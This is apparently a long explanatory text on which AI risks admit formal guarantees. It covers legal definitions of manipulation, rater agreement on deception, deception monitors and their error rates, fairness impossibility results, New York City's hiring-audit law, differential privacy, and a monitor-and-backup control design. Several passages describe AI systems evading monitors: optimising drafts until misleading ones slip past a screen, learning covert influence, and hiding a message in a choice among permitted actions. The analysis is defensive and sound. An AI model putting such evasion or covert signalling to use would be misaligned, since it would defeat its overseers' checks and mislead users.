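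| Dimension | Meaning in Carroll and colleagues | Closest wording in Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Changing people increases the system's reward in training | None |
| Intent | The system reasons or plans how its behaviour will serve an objective | "Purposefully" manipulative techniques, with the "objective" or the "effect" of distorting behaviour |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Techniques that are "subliminal" or "deceptive" |
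| Harm | The influence leaves the person worse off | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

Suppose a companion chatbot is trained with rewards for long conversations, and it writes "I'll be lonely without you" when a user wants to go to bed. The incentive is clear from the training. Testing for intent would require checking whether the chatbot still writes this when the user has already decided to stay. Whether the message is covert depends on what the user must be unaware of, since the user can read the message but may not know what the training rewarded. Whether it is harmful may depend on how much sleep the user loses, such as ten minutes once or an hour every night.

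Banning all intentional influence would avoid having to define harm, but Carroll and colleagues object that it would also ban software that chooses exercises to improve a student's mathematics. Influence that people barely notice isn't always harmful either. Changing the default on an organ donor form greatly increases registrations, and some people consider that a benefit.

Article 5(1)(a) is no more exact. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the article prohibits a practice only if all its conditions hold. The logic is simple, but the conditions contain words of degree. The system must "materially" distort behaviour by "appreciably" impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, and must be "reasonably likely" to cause "significant" harm. A court can interpret these words case by case, but a runtime monitor would need a threshold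 for each in advance.

Readers of the Act also disagree about intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the final text, connects the word "purposefully" with intent and uses intent to distinguish systematic manipulation from accidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even without intent to manipulate. On that reading, a company could break the law if its chatbot learned to manipulate users, even if nobody wanted it to.

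The European Commission adopted guidelines on the prohibitions in February 2025. They give the Commission's interpretation and link the ban to existing rules against subliminal advertising. Justine Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that they are not binding. A court could therefore find that a system breaks the law even if it satisfies a formal specification based on the guidelines.

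### How far human raters agree

If people reliably recognised deception and manipulation, their judgements could replace a definition. Researchers test this by giving the same material to several raters. The percentage of matching answers can mislead, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is 0 if raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. *Krippendorff's alpha* uses a similar scale.

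Four recent datasets differ widely:

- *Lies We Can See* (2026) had people label deceptive acts in the logs of a game in which some AI agents were impostors.
- *DECOR* (2026) had two experts on deception by language models label 600 scenarios, using three defined categories: inventing facts, leaving out important risks and being deliberately vague.
- *CLAIM* (2025) had its four researchers label courtroom dialogues with 11 manipulation techniques and measured agreement on 100 of them.
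- *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) recruited 247 online annotators to rate conversations between AI agents, 53 of which two people rated. They answered questions about how the agents influenced each other, then judged whether an automatic scorer had correctly identified techniques such as manipulation.

| Dataset | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|
| *Lies We Can See* | 0.79 |
| *DECOR*, AI responses | Above 0.80 in most subject areas, 0.55 in education |
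| *CLAIM*, techniques | 0.41 |
| *Inter-Agent Influence*, questions about influence | 0.27 |
| *Inter-Agent Influence*, judging the scorer | 0.14 |

The online annotators who judged the scorer gave the same answer 76 per cent of the time. Their kappa was 0.14, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 72 per cent agreement. The annotators rejected around a third of the scorer's findings of manipulation, social engineering and a technique called commitment, compared with a fifth of its other findings. One dispute was over whether describing a problem in a different light counts as manipulation.

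Raters agreed more on tasks where part of the question was settled in advance. In the game, the raters knew which agents were impostors, and in *DECOR* two specialists worked from the same three categories. This suggests that people agree more when given a narrower concept, although the datasets also differ in their material and raters. A narrow concept may still leave out some of what people mean by deception, even if raters agree on how to apply it.

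*CLAIM* also tried to keep only dialogues on which most raters agreed. That makes its labels more reliable, but a detector that does well on these dialogues has not been tested on the most disputed cases.

Asking for a score instead of a yes or no does not remove the problem. For *CogManip* (2026), people and an AI judge scored 1,680 dialogues for manipulation. Some people used a range from 0 to 120, while the AI judge's scores mostly fell between 20 and 40. The correlation between human and AI scores was 0.459 after adjustment for these differences, so one set of scores accounts for only about 21 per cent of the variation in the other. *CogManip* nevertheless presents the correlation as strong evidence of consistency.

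### Measuring beliefs and intentions

A formal definition of deception refers to the system's beliefs and intentions, so researchers want to measure these inside the model. *Interpretability* research tries to work out what a neural network's internal numbers represent. Carroll and colleagues cite evidence that language models trained only on records of board games learned to represent the position of the pieces, and that game-playing agents had internal patterns corresponding to the status of a flag they had to capture.

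Those results are encouraging, but researchers could check them against the actual board or flag, and they have no comparable record of what a travel assistant intended. Carroll and colleagues found no consensus on how to measure intent or how much of it should count. They also warn that an AI system's concepts may differ so much from human ones that researchers examining its internals would not recognize a plan to influence someone.

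Many practical detectors therefore judge what the model writes. *DECOR* labels both the final response and the reasoning the model writes beforehand, which may contain evidence of a plan. But written reasoning is still an output, and it may leave out whatever determined the answer.

*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compares a monitor of this kind with the majority view of human annotators. The monitor caught 88.9 per cent of the responses that people labelled deceptive and wrongly flagged 11.4 per cent of the others. These rates exclude responses labelled unclear, which are likely to be the hardest. *Confidently Deceptive* acknowledges that nobody has true labels for the responses, so the figures measure agreement with people rather than how often the monitor detects deception.

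Even if the human labels were perfect, these error rates would not support a guarantee. Suppose one response in 100 is deceptive and the monitor performs as well as it did in the test. Among 10,000 responses, it would catch 89 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 1,130 honest ones. Blocking every flagged response would stop nearly 13 honest responses for each deceptive one, and 11 deceptive responses would still reach users.

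### Narrower requirements

Designers can replace "does not deceive" with requirements that a program can check. Each of the following catches only some failures.

| Requirement | A case it catches | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The system discloses that it is an AI before a conversation begins | A lonely user believes that a companion chatbot is a woman in the next town | The chatbot introduces itself as an AI, then pressures the user to buy a subscription |
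| Every factual statement matches an entry in a fixed database | The travel assistant claims that a flight leaves at 9:00, but the timetable lists 7:00 | The assistant discourages the passenger by mentioning two real crashes |
| Every answer complies with a written policy | A shop's assistant promises a refund after 60 days, but the policy allows 30 | The assistant correctly describes the 30-day refund but does not mention a free repair that would suit the customer better |

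Disclosure is the easiest to guarantee, because the surrounding software can display a fixed notice before it passes on any of the model's text. This is a "before" rule, and the model cannot remove the notice. The other two requirements depend on how the system expresses its answers. If a departure time arrives in its own field, a program can compare it exactly with a timetable. But if the assistant writes "You'll have a lazy morning before your flight", another language model has to infer the departure time. The check then no longer belongs with the hand-written formal specifications at Level 3 of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, because it relies on an opaque model to interpret the words.

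A written policy can be stricter than a database because it can also require that certain information be disclosed. The shop could require its assistant to mention repairs whenever it describes refunds. That would catch the case in the table, but the assistant could still bury the repair offer under five paragraphs about refund forms.

A more ambitious form of disclosure would reveal the manipulation itself. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests whether an interface for this purpose reduces the shift in users' beliefs during a conversation with a manipulative AI. Belief shift is measurable, but it is a proxy for manipulation. Good teaching also causes large shifts, and a manipulative assistant may cause none if it talks a user out of reconsidering a bad investment.

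### Goodhart's law and what a narrow guarantee removes

A proxy that is accurate on ordinary examples can still fail badly under optimisation (Goodhart's law), because an optimiser searches for whatever scores well, including cases where the proxy is wrong.

Suppose one in ten of a sales assistant's drafts is misleading, and a screening program catches 99 per cent of the misleading ones. If the assistant writes one draft per customer, a misleading answer gets past the screen about once in every 1,000 conversations. Suppose it instead writes 1,000 drafts per customer, discards those the screen catches, and sends the one most likely to produce a sale. About 100 of the drafts are misleading. If the screen's errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. If misleading answers sell best, most customers now receive one, although the screen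 is as accurate as before.

Training can have a similar effect without any explicit search, because it reinforces whatever scored well. Carroll and colleagues point out that a model trained to win human approval has an incentive to win it by any available means. They mention that language models often sound authoritative when wrong, possibly because a confident tone persuades the people who rate their answers. Richens and colleagues apply Goodhart's law to the aripiprazole doses, where pursuing the last 2 per cent of the treatment's effect caused most of the harm.

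Proxies for manipulation can fail in the same way. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts that more covert influence tends to be more manipulative, but warns that using covertness as a proxy can backfire. A company could train a chatbot to reduce the number of users who report hidden influence, and the chatbot might learn to influence them in ways they never notice, so that reports fall while the influence becomes more covert.

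An exact check on a narrow requirement does not fail like this, because it has no random errors for an optimiser to find. If the software inserts every fare directly from a correct database and the assistant has no other way to state a price, searching through a million drafts will not produce a wrong fare. A company that receives 60 complaints about wrong fares and 40 about misleading sales talk could eliminate the fare complaints without defining deception.

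The other 40 may then increase, because an assistant that can no longer win sales by quoting false fares may learn to win them with alarming but true facts about the alternatives. The total number of misled customers may therefore fall by less than 60. The company should also say exactly what the guarantee covers. "All fares come from the current database" is accurate, but "our assistant does not deceive you" could lead customers to trust the sales talk as well.

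## Unfair outcomes and loss of privacy

Unlike manipulation, which has no agreed formal definition, fairness has several. A computer can calculate each measure of fairness from a table of decisions and outcomes. But the definitions conflict, so someone has to choose one, and people disadvantaged by the choice have reason to object. Privacy once looked just as hard to define, but one part of it now has an exact, widely used definition.

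### Three definitions of a fair risk label

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) examined a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants by how likely they are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct, but they relied on different definitions of fairness.

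Three definitions are common for a program that labels people high or low risk:

- *Equal selection rates*: the program labels the same share of each group high risk.
- *Equal error rates*: the program makes both kinds of mistake equally often in each group. The *false positive rate* is the share of people who do not reoffend but get a high-risk label. The *false negative rate* is the share of people who do reoffend but get a low-risk label.
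- *Equal predictive value*: among people with a high-risk label, the same share of each group reoffends.

Chouldechova considers equal selection rates suitable for hiring or university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. The other two definitions both seem reasonable for a court, but an identity connects them:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the *base rate*, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV is the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but p differs, FPR must differ too, unless it is zero in both.

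Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50 and 20 per cent. In both groups, the predictive value is 80 per cent and the false negative rate is 20 per cent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 400 | 160 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
| Predictive value | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
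| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

Among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely as those in group B to get a high-risk label. Chouldechova shows how such a gap can affect sentences. If a low-risk label leads to one year in prison and a high-risk label to three, people who would not reoffend serve 1.4 years on average in group A and 1.1 in group B.

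The court could repair this in several ways, but each breaks something else:

- It could let the false positive rate in group B rise to 20 per cent. The program would then wrongly label 160 people in that group, as many as it labels correctly, so a high-risk label would be right 80 per cent of the time in group A but only 50 per cent in group B.
- It could cut the false positive rate in group A to 5 per cent and keep the predictive value at 80 per cent. The program would then miss 80 per cent of the people in group A who reoffend.
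- It could label half of each group high risk. Only 200 people in group B reoffend, so at least 300 of that group's 500 labels would be wrong.

In the COMPAS data, the base rates of reoffending were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so some imbalance in the error rates was unavoidable wherever the predictive values were equal. The base rates are also open to dispute, because records of reoffending often show only whether police arrested someone again. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded rates will differ even if the groups behave the same way.

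### The theorem and its exceptions

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for programs that give each person a probability instead of a label. They considered three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: of the people in each group who get a score of 30 per cent, 30 per cent reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
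- *Balance for the positive class*: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the negative class*: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A little algebra shows why these conflict. Let y be the average score of people who reoffend and x the average score of people who do not. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so py + (1 − p)x = p. With the base rates above, this gives two equations:

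- Group A: 0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5
- Group B: 0.2y + 0.8x = 0.2

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0. The program would have to give a score of 100 per cent to everyone who will reoffend and zero to everyone else, so it could never make a mistake.

Perfect prediction is therefore one exception to the theorem. The other is equal base rates, because the two equations then become one. Equal base rates do not guarantee that a program meets the conditions. It can always meet them by giving everyone the base rate as a score, but a judge would learn nothing about individual defendants from that score. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a program can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

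Yes-or-no labels allow a further exception. A program that labels people high risk only when they are certain to reoffend has a false positive rate of zero in both groups, whatever the base rates. If it also misses the same share of reoffenders in each group, the two groups have equal error rates and predictive values. Predictions about human behaviour are seldom that certain.

The theorem applies to any way of calculating the scores, so replacing the program with a human judge does not remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

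### Context in European law

A legislature could settle which definition of fairness applies by writing one into law. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) argues that European non-discrimination law deliberately does not do this. The law provides no fixed, uniform framework for testing an AI system, and judges interpret it according to the context of each case.

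Suppose a program rejects job applicants who cannot lift 30 kg, and so rejects more women than men. Under EU law, an employer can justify such a test if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The test might be lawful for a warehouse job but not for an office job, even if the selection rates are identical, so no formula that uses only those rates can classify both cases correctly. A court may also have to decide whom to compare, such as all applicants or only those qualified for the job.

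Wachter and colleagues still see a role for statistics. They propose consistent procedures for identifying and assessing automated discrimination, with the interpretation left to judges. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) adds that the moral assumptions behind both fairness metrics and legal reasoning often go unstated. Requiring equal error rates, for example, assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, which is doubtful if they reflect biased policing.

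### The case for a stated metric

The argument that fairness depends on context is a strong reason not to let a metric decide whether results are fair, but a weaker reason not to use one to flag results for review. A company that promises only to be fair in context can look at its results first and then choose whichever definition they satisfy. If the law instead fixes a metric in advance and requires companies to publish the underlying counts, outsiders can recalculate the figure and compare companies.

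US agencies already use a metric, the *four-fifths rule*, to flag possible discrimination in employment cases. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes this as a rule of thumb that prompts further investigation. An employer may pass the test while still discriminating, or have a good explanation for failing it.

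A known threshold also gives employers a target they can meet without treating women more fairly. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer selects 50 men and 30 women. The women's selection rate is 60 per cent of the men's. If the employer changes its advertising so that 25 of the women it would have rejected never apply, it still selects 30 women, but now out of 75, or 40 per cent, and the ratio rises to exactly 80 per cent. Proxies usually have this weakness, and an auditor could detect the change only with data on who saw the advertisements.

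### New York City's published ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to get an independent *bias audit* every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit must report an *impact ratio* for each sex, race or ethnic group and for combinations of them. This ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

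Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, according to city guidance, employers don't have to act on the results. Experience with the law can therefore show whether publication works, but not whether a fairness threshold would.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. They could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because it covers a tool only if at least one of these is true:

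- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other factor.
- The employer uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

An employer is covered if it gives a tool's score 40 per cent of the weight and two other factors 30 per cent each, but not if it weights all three equally, unless it lets the score overrule other conclusions. Outsiders cannot see the weights, so they cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation. *Null Compliance* also points out that publishing nothing can cost an employer less. Fines could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a published audit might help someone bring a discrimination case, which can cost far more.

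Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every published audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. *Null Compliance* found that nearly all the ratios in its smaller sample were above 0.8. These findings can both be true because an audit contains many ratios. If each audit had 20 ratios, and each ratio independently had a 4 per cent chance of being below 0.8, more than half of the audits would contain at least one below 0.8.

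The most selected group has a ratio of 1 by definition, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54 per cent of the audits reported one that did. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. For example, the law lets them leave out the ratios of groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. As with the 52 programmers and the speed limit, people interpreted an apparently exact rule differently.

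A larger problem was that 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.9, but it also assesses 20 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 20 are women and the tool rejects them, the women's rate is 45/120 and the ratio is 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, of the ratios for which the audits gave enough information, 70 per cent could be below 0.8 under this kind of worst-case assumption. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

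Some audits had little connection with the tool's actual use. The law allows artificial test data when there are too few real records, and some auditors gave invented applicants random scores. The law also allows auditors to pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes little or no data on its own applicants.

The required measure can also miss how an employer uses a tool that gives scores. For these tools, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the women's selection rate is a quarter of the men's.

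The New York State Comptroller published the latest official audit of the law in December 2025. The audit called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the department. This matters because the department had relied mainly on complaints, and National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that it received very few.

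The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026 it had a larger budget and more staff, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), in which the law firm WilmerHale warns companies about tougher enforcement in general.

These failures are weak evidence against using stated metrics, because most came from the law's scope, poor data and lax enforcement. Publication also let outsiders find the errors. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central archive, a standard format and a ban on overwriting old audits. But a stated metric depends on many decisions outside its formula. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city left auditors to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

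Governments also disagree about whether unequal results are unfair in themselves. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of *disparate impact*, in which a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. In December 2025, New York State expressly added disparate impact to its human rights law. Employers there can defend a practice as job-related and necessary if no less discriminatory alternative would serve the same need, according to National Law Review. Connecticut based parts of its new law on New York City's but chose disclosure over bias audits, also according to National Law Review.

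### An exact definition of one kind of privacy

Published statistics can reveal facts about individuals even if they contain no names. Suppose a company reports that its ten employees earn $50,000 on average. One leaves, and the company reports an average of $48,000 for the remaining nine. The totals are $500,000 and $432,000, so anyone can work out that the person who left earned $68,000.

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's data can affect what a program publishes. The program must add some randomness. It is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results,

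P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

Here M(D) is the result of running the program M on the database D. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0, the results have the same probabilities whatever the data, so they are useless. Larger values allow more accurate results but protect people less.

A survey about drug use shows what one value of ε means. Each person secretly flips a coin. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user answers "yes" 75 per cent of the time and anyone else 25 per cent. Either answer is at most three times as likely from one group as from the other, and e^1.1 is about 3, so ε is about 1.1.

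The survey can still measure drug use in the population. If a share p of people use drugs, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.25 + 0.5p, so 40 per cent "yes" answers imply that about 30 per cent use drugs. With 10,000 people, the standard error of this estimate is about one percentage point. With 100 people it is about ten, so estimates for small groups are much less accurate.

Suppose an employer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a worker uses drugs, and then learns that the worker answered "yes". The odds were 1 to 9, and the answer can at most triple them to 3 to 9, a 25 per cent chance. The limit on the change in odds holds however much the employer already knows and however much computing power it has.

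Privacy losses add up over repeated releases. If the worker answers the same question in ten surveys with fresh coin flips each time, ε rises to about 11 and the odds can change by a factor of up to 3^10, or about 59,000. A database can prevent this with a *privacy budget*. If the budget is 1.1 and each query uses 0.1, the database answers eleven queries and refuses the twelfth. The budget works like the purchasing agent's spending cap, but differential privacy itself is a hyperproperty, so nobody can check it from one published result.

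### Privacy harms it leaves out

Differential privacy covers what others can learn from a program's output because a person's data was included. Many other losses of privacy fall outside it:

- *Conclusions about groups.* A study finds that welders often lose their hearing, and an insurer raises the premium of a welder who took no part in it. The study would have reached the same conclusion without any one participant, so the definition treats this as harmless.
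- *Collection and theft.* If a company gathers everyone's exact locations and adds noise only to its published maps, a thief or a curious employee can still read the original records.
- *Data shared by several people.* Protection for one person at ε = 1.1 allows a factor of 3. If five relatives in a database reveal the same inherited disease, the factor for the whole family can reach 3^5, or 243.
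- *Disclosure to the wrong person.* If an AI assistant emails a user's diagnosis to her employer, noise in published statistics does not help her. Preventing this takes a rule about who may receive which records, as in health-privacy law.

A claim of differential privacy therefore means little unless the buyer knows the value of ε, how many releases it covers, who can see the original data and what counts as one person's data. If a taxi company protects each trip at ε = 0.1, a customer with 50 trips may have a total ε of 5, which allows that customer's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 148.

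The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current official US guidance, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), in its final form in March 2025. It uses a pyramid to organize the factors a buyer should consider, and describes "privacy hazards", common mistakes in turning the mathematics into working software. NIST says that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used differential privacy successfully, but that a lack of standards makes it harder to adopt. It gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. The definition of differential privacy does not support this promise, because at any ε above zero the output can still change the odds of re-identification.

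### Why privacy gained a definition that people use

Designers control the noise their program adds, so they can prove from its design that it satisfies differential privacy for a given ε. They don't need to know what an attacker knows or how anyone's life turns out. Equal error rates, by contrast, depend on outcomes that may never become known. An employer cannot find out how well rejected applicants would have done the job, and a court cannot find out whether someone it kept in prison would have reoffended.

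Differential privacy also does not conflict with other demands for privacy. Someone worried about stolen records can accept it and ask for encryption as well. With fairness, however, choosing equal predictive value usually means accepting unequal error rates, and people in group A who would never have reoffended can show exactly how that choice harmed them.

People still disagree about how large ε should be, because a smaller value protects individuals better but makes the statistics less accurate. That dispute is only about a number, like the one over a car's following distance, whereas people still disagree about the formula for fairness. An employer can state which ratio it will maintain, for which applicants and over what period, and an auditor can check whether it does, but a rejected applicant may still have good reason to call the result unfair.

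## Deciding which capabilities can carry a guarantee

The five questions about measurement, thresholds, records, models and room to act are for sorting individual requirements. A hospital or company also has to decide which tasks to give an AI system. Almost any task has some exact requirements. These can cover most of what might go wrong in dosing, but they cover very little of it in conversation.

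### What makes a domain specifiable enough

Seven features make a domain suitable for guarantees. Engineers can build some of them, but others depend on facts about the world or on decisions by other people.

| Feature | Example in drug dosing | Can engineers supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Few relevant variables | Dose, time and breathing rate | Partly, by narrowing the task |
| A well-tested model | How fast the body clears the drug | No, although they can pay for studies |
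| A threshold that an accountable body has accepted | An hourly limit approved by the hospital | No, someone with authority must accept it |
| A bounded action set, a fixed list of permitted actions | A short list of pump settings | Yes |
| Complete mediation, so that no action bypasses the check | One wire to the pump's motor | Yes for a simple device, with difficulty for a networked computer |
| A safe fallback state | Delivering nothing for a while | Sometimes |
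| Slow change | The body clears the drug over hours | No, but they can recheck the model often |

A project can usually create a bounded action set with enough money and effort, but if the domain lacks a well-tested model, the project may have to wait for science that nobody has done yet.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal, draws a similar boundary. It recommends the approach for domains that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic behaviour, where tiny initial differences soon become large ones. Its examples include electrical grids and supply chains. It describes the approach as less suitable where the result depends on what individual people do, unless their differences average out.

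For example, suppose a million homes each use 1 kW on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kW. If the homes vary independently, their total demand averages 1,000 MW with a standard deviation of 1 MW, or 0.1 per cent. A grid operator can plan for that total without predicting what any household will do. But a cold evening raises demand in every home at once, so the model also has to include the weather. A chatbot's effect on one user does not average out in this way, and the same defence does not describe its approach as promising for chatbots.

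### An untrusted AI, a monitor and a backup

In a suitable domain, the AI can remain unverified. It proposes each action, a verified monitor checks the proposal, and a simple backup controller takes over if the check fails. In one version, the *black-box simplex architecture*, the monitor checks only that the backup could still bring the system back to safety. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that this check needs to look only a short way ahead, with a minimum of two time steps.

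Suppose an AI controls the heater in a chemical tank that must never exceed 80°C, and a backup system can switch the heater off. After the heater is off, heat stored in its casing can still raise the temperature by up to 4 degrees before the tank starts to cool. The backup can therefore keep the tank within its limit if it switches the heater off before the temperature passes 76°C.

The backup can take over only at the end of the current minute, so the monitor has to allow for two minutes of heating. Each minute it does the following:

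1. It measures the temperature, T.
2. It adds 3 degrees for the minute already under way and 3 for the next.
3. If T + 6 is at most 76, it lets the AI control the next minute.
4. Otherwise, the backup takes over when the current minute ends.

If the tank is at 70°C, the AI keeps control. A minute later the tank may be at 73°C, and the monitor calls in the backup. The tank can reach 76°C before the backup takes over and 80°C afterwards, so it stays within the limit. The limit holds however the AI chooses its actions, but only if the tank can't rise more than 3 degrees at each step before the backup takes over, or more than 4 degrees afterwards. The AI also loses control whenever the tank passes 70°C, which may slow production.

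The AI still chooses among the actions the monitor permits. If 1,024 delivery schedules satisfy the rules, an AI could encode a 10-bit message in its choice. Designers can limit this by requiring a proof that the proposed answer is the only correct one, for example by asking for the first valid schedule in a fixed order. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

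### Outside the declared operating conditions

The tank's figures hold only for certain liquids, fill levels and room temperatures. Engineers should list these *declared operating conditions* with the guarantee, and the monitor should check that they are still met. If the tank warms by 5 degrees in one minute, the model is wrong even if the temperature is still only 60°C. The backup should then take over without waiting for the tank to approach its limit.

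Some departures cannot be detected this way. If a nurse loads a cartridge of the wrong strength into a pain pump, the motor turns exactly as the model predicts. Others show up only after the system has moved outside its safe region, so the safety margin must cover the delay before detection.

The backup also has to work outside the declared conditions, so it needs weaker assumptions than the main controller. A backup that only switches off the heater, for example, will not protect the tank from a fire underneath it.

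A sensitive monitor will sometimes hand over control when nothing is wrong. If it checks once a minute and one check in 1,000 gives a false alarm, it will interrupt the AI about 1.4 times a day. Staff may then start ignoring the alarms, as they did with the soft limits on infusion pumps.

A harder problem arises when the system has no safe stop, as with an aircraft in flight or a ventilator that keeps a patient alive. Designers then have several options:

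- *A backup that keeps working.* A ventilator could return to a fixed breathing rhythm chosen by a doctor.
- *A handover to a person.* If a nurse needs three minutes to arrive, the backup must keep the patient safe for at least three minutes.
- *A condition for starting.* An aircraft can refuse to take off unless it has enough fuel to reach a second airport.
- *Permission for a limited time.* Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. This helps only if a safe mode exists.

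If none of these works, engineers can at most bound how often the system will need to stop but have no way to do so. If they cannot support that bound with evidence, they should keep the AI out of the control loop.

### A pain pump that talks with the patient

In this example, an AI adjusts a patient-controlled pain pump and answers the patient's questions. As before, the settings are illustrative and not clinical advice. The AI can choose a dose of 0.5, 0.75 or 1 mg and a lockout of 10, 15 or 20 minutes, which gives nine settings. The pump has no background flow. A separate checker controls the motor and applies the rolling limit of 5 mg per hour. Because the doses now vary in size, the checker has to add up milligrams instead of counting doses.

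If the AI fails, the pump returns to a setting chosen by the prescriber. If the breathing sensor fails, the pump delivers nothing and raises an alarm.

| Property | Predicate | Threshold | Main assumptions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly dose cap | Drug commanded in any 60 minutes | At most 5 mg | The motor obeys only the checker | Guaranteed |
| Approved settings | Dose size and lockout | One of nine pairs | Only the prescriber can change the list | Guaranteed |
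| No dose after a bad reading | Latest breathing rate, and the age of the reading | At least 10 breaths a minute, at most 30 seconds old | The sensor's signal reaches the checker directly | Guaranteed |
| Correct dose figure | Total on the screen minus total in the pump's log | Zero | The AI cannot write to that part of the screen | Guaranteed |
| Drug entering the vein | Drug delivered in any 60 minutes | At most 5 mg | The cartridge has the right strength and the pump measures accurately | Guaranteed under a stated assumption |
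| Drug in the body | Amount not yet cleared | At most 20 mg | The body clears half in six hours or less, the patient gets no other opioid, and delivery is accurate | Guaranteed under a stated assumption |
| Alarm to the nurses | Time from a bad reading to a signal at their station | At most 10 seconds | The hospital network delivers the signal within 5 seconds | Guaranteed under a stated assumption |
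| Adequate breathing | Enough oxygen taken in and carbon dioxide removed | Disputed | No model covers every patient | Testing and human review |
| Adequate pain relief | The patient's own report of pain | Differs between patients | The report is accurate and the drug works | Testing and human review |
| Honest conversation | No agreed predicate | None | No list of assumptions would be enough | Testing and human review |

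The "guaranteed" properties also depend on assumptions, but only about the device, which the manufacturer designs and can inspect. The properties with a stated assumption depend on patients, staff or the hospital's network.

The limit on drug in the body shows how a conservative rule can replace exact knowledge. The checker keeps an estimate of the amount and reduces it as slowly as the assumption allows, by half every six hours. If the patient clears the drug faster, the estimate is too high, which errs on the safe side. The checker refuses any dose that would take the estimate above 20 mg. A patient who receives 5 mg an hour reaches that limit after about five and a half hours, and can then receive only about 2.3 mg an hour.

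The rule about bad readings guarantees less than it appears to. It would not have stopped the pump for the woman whose doctors suspected a stroke, because her breathing was shallow but not slow. The hospital could add a carbon dioxide sensor, but it would still have to decide what level should stop the pump.

The pump can also follow every exact rule and still leave the patient in severe pain. If the AI always chooses 0.5 mg with a 20-minute lockout, the patient gets at most 1.5 mg an hour, which may be too little. Requiring a minimum dose would conflict with the rule that stops doses when breathing slows.

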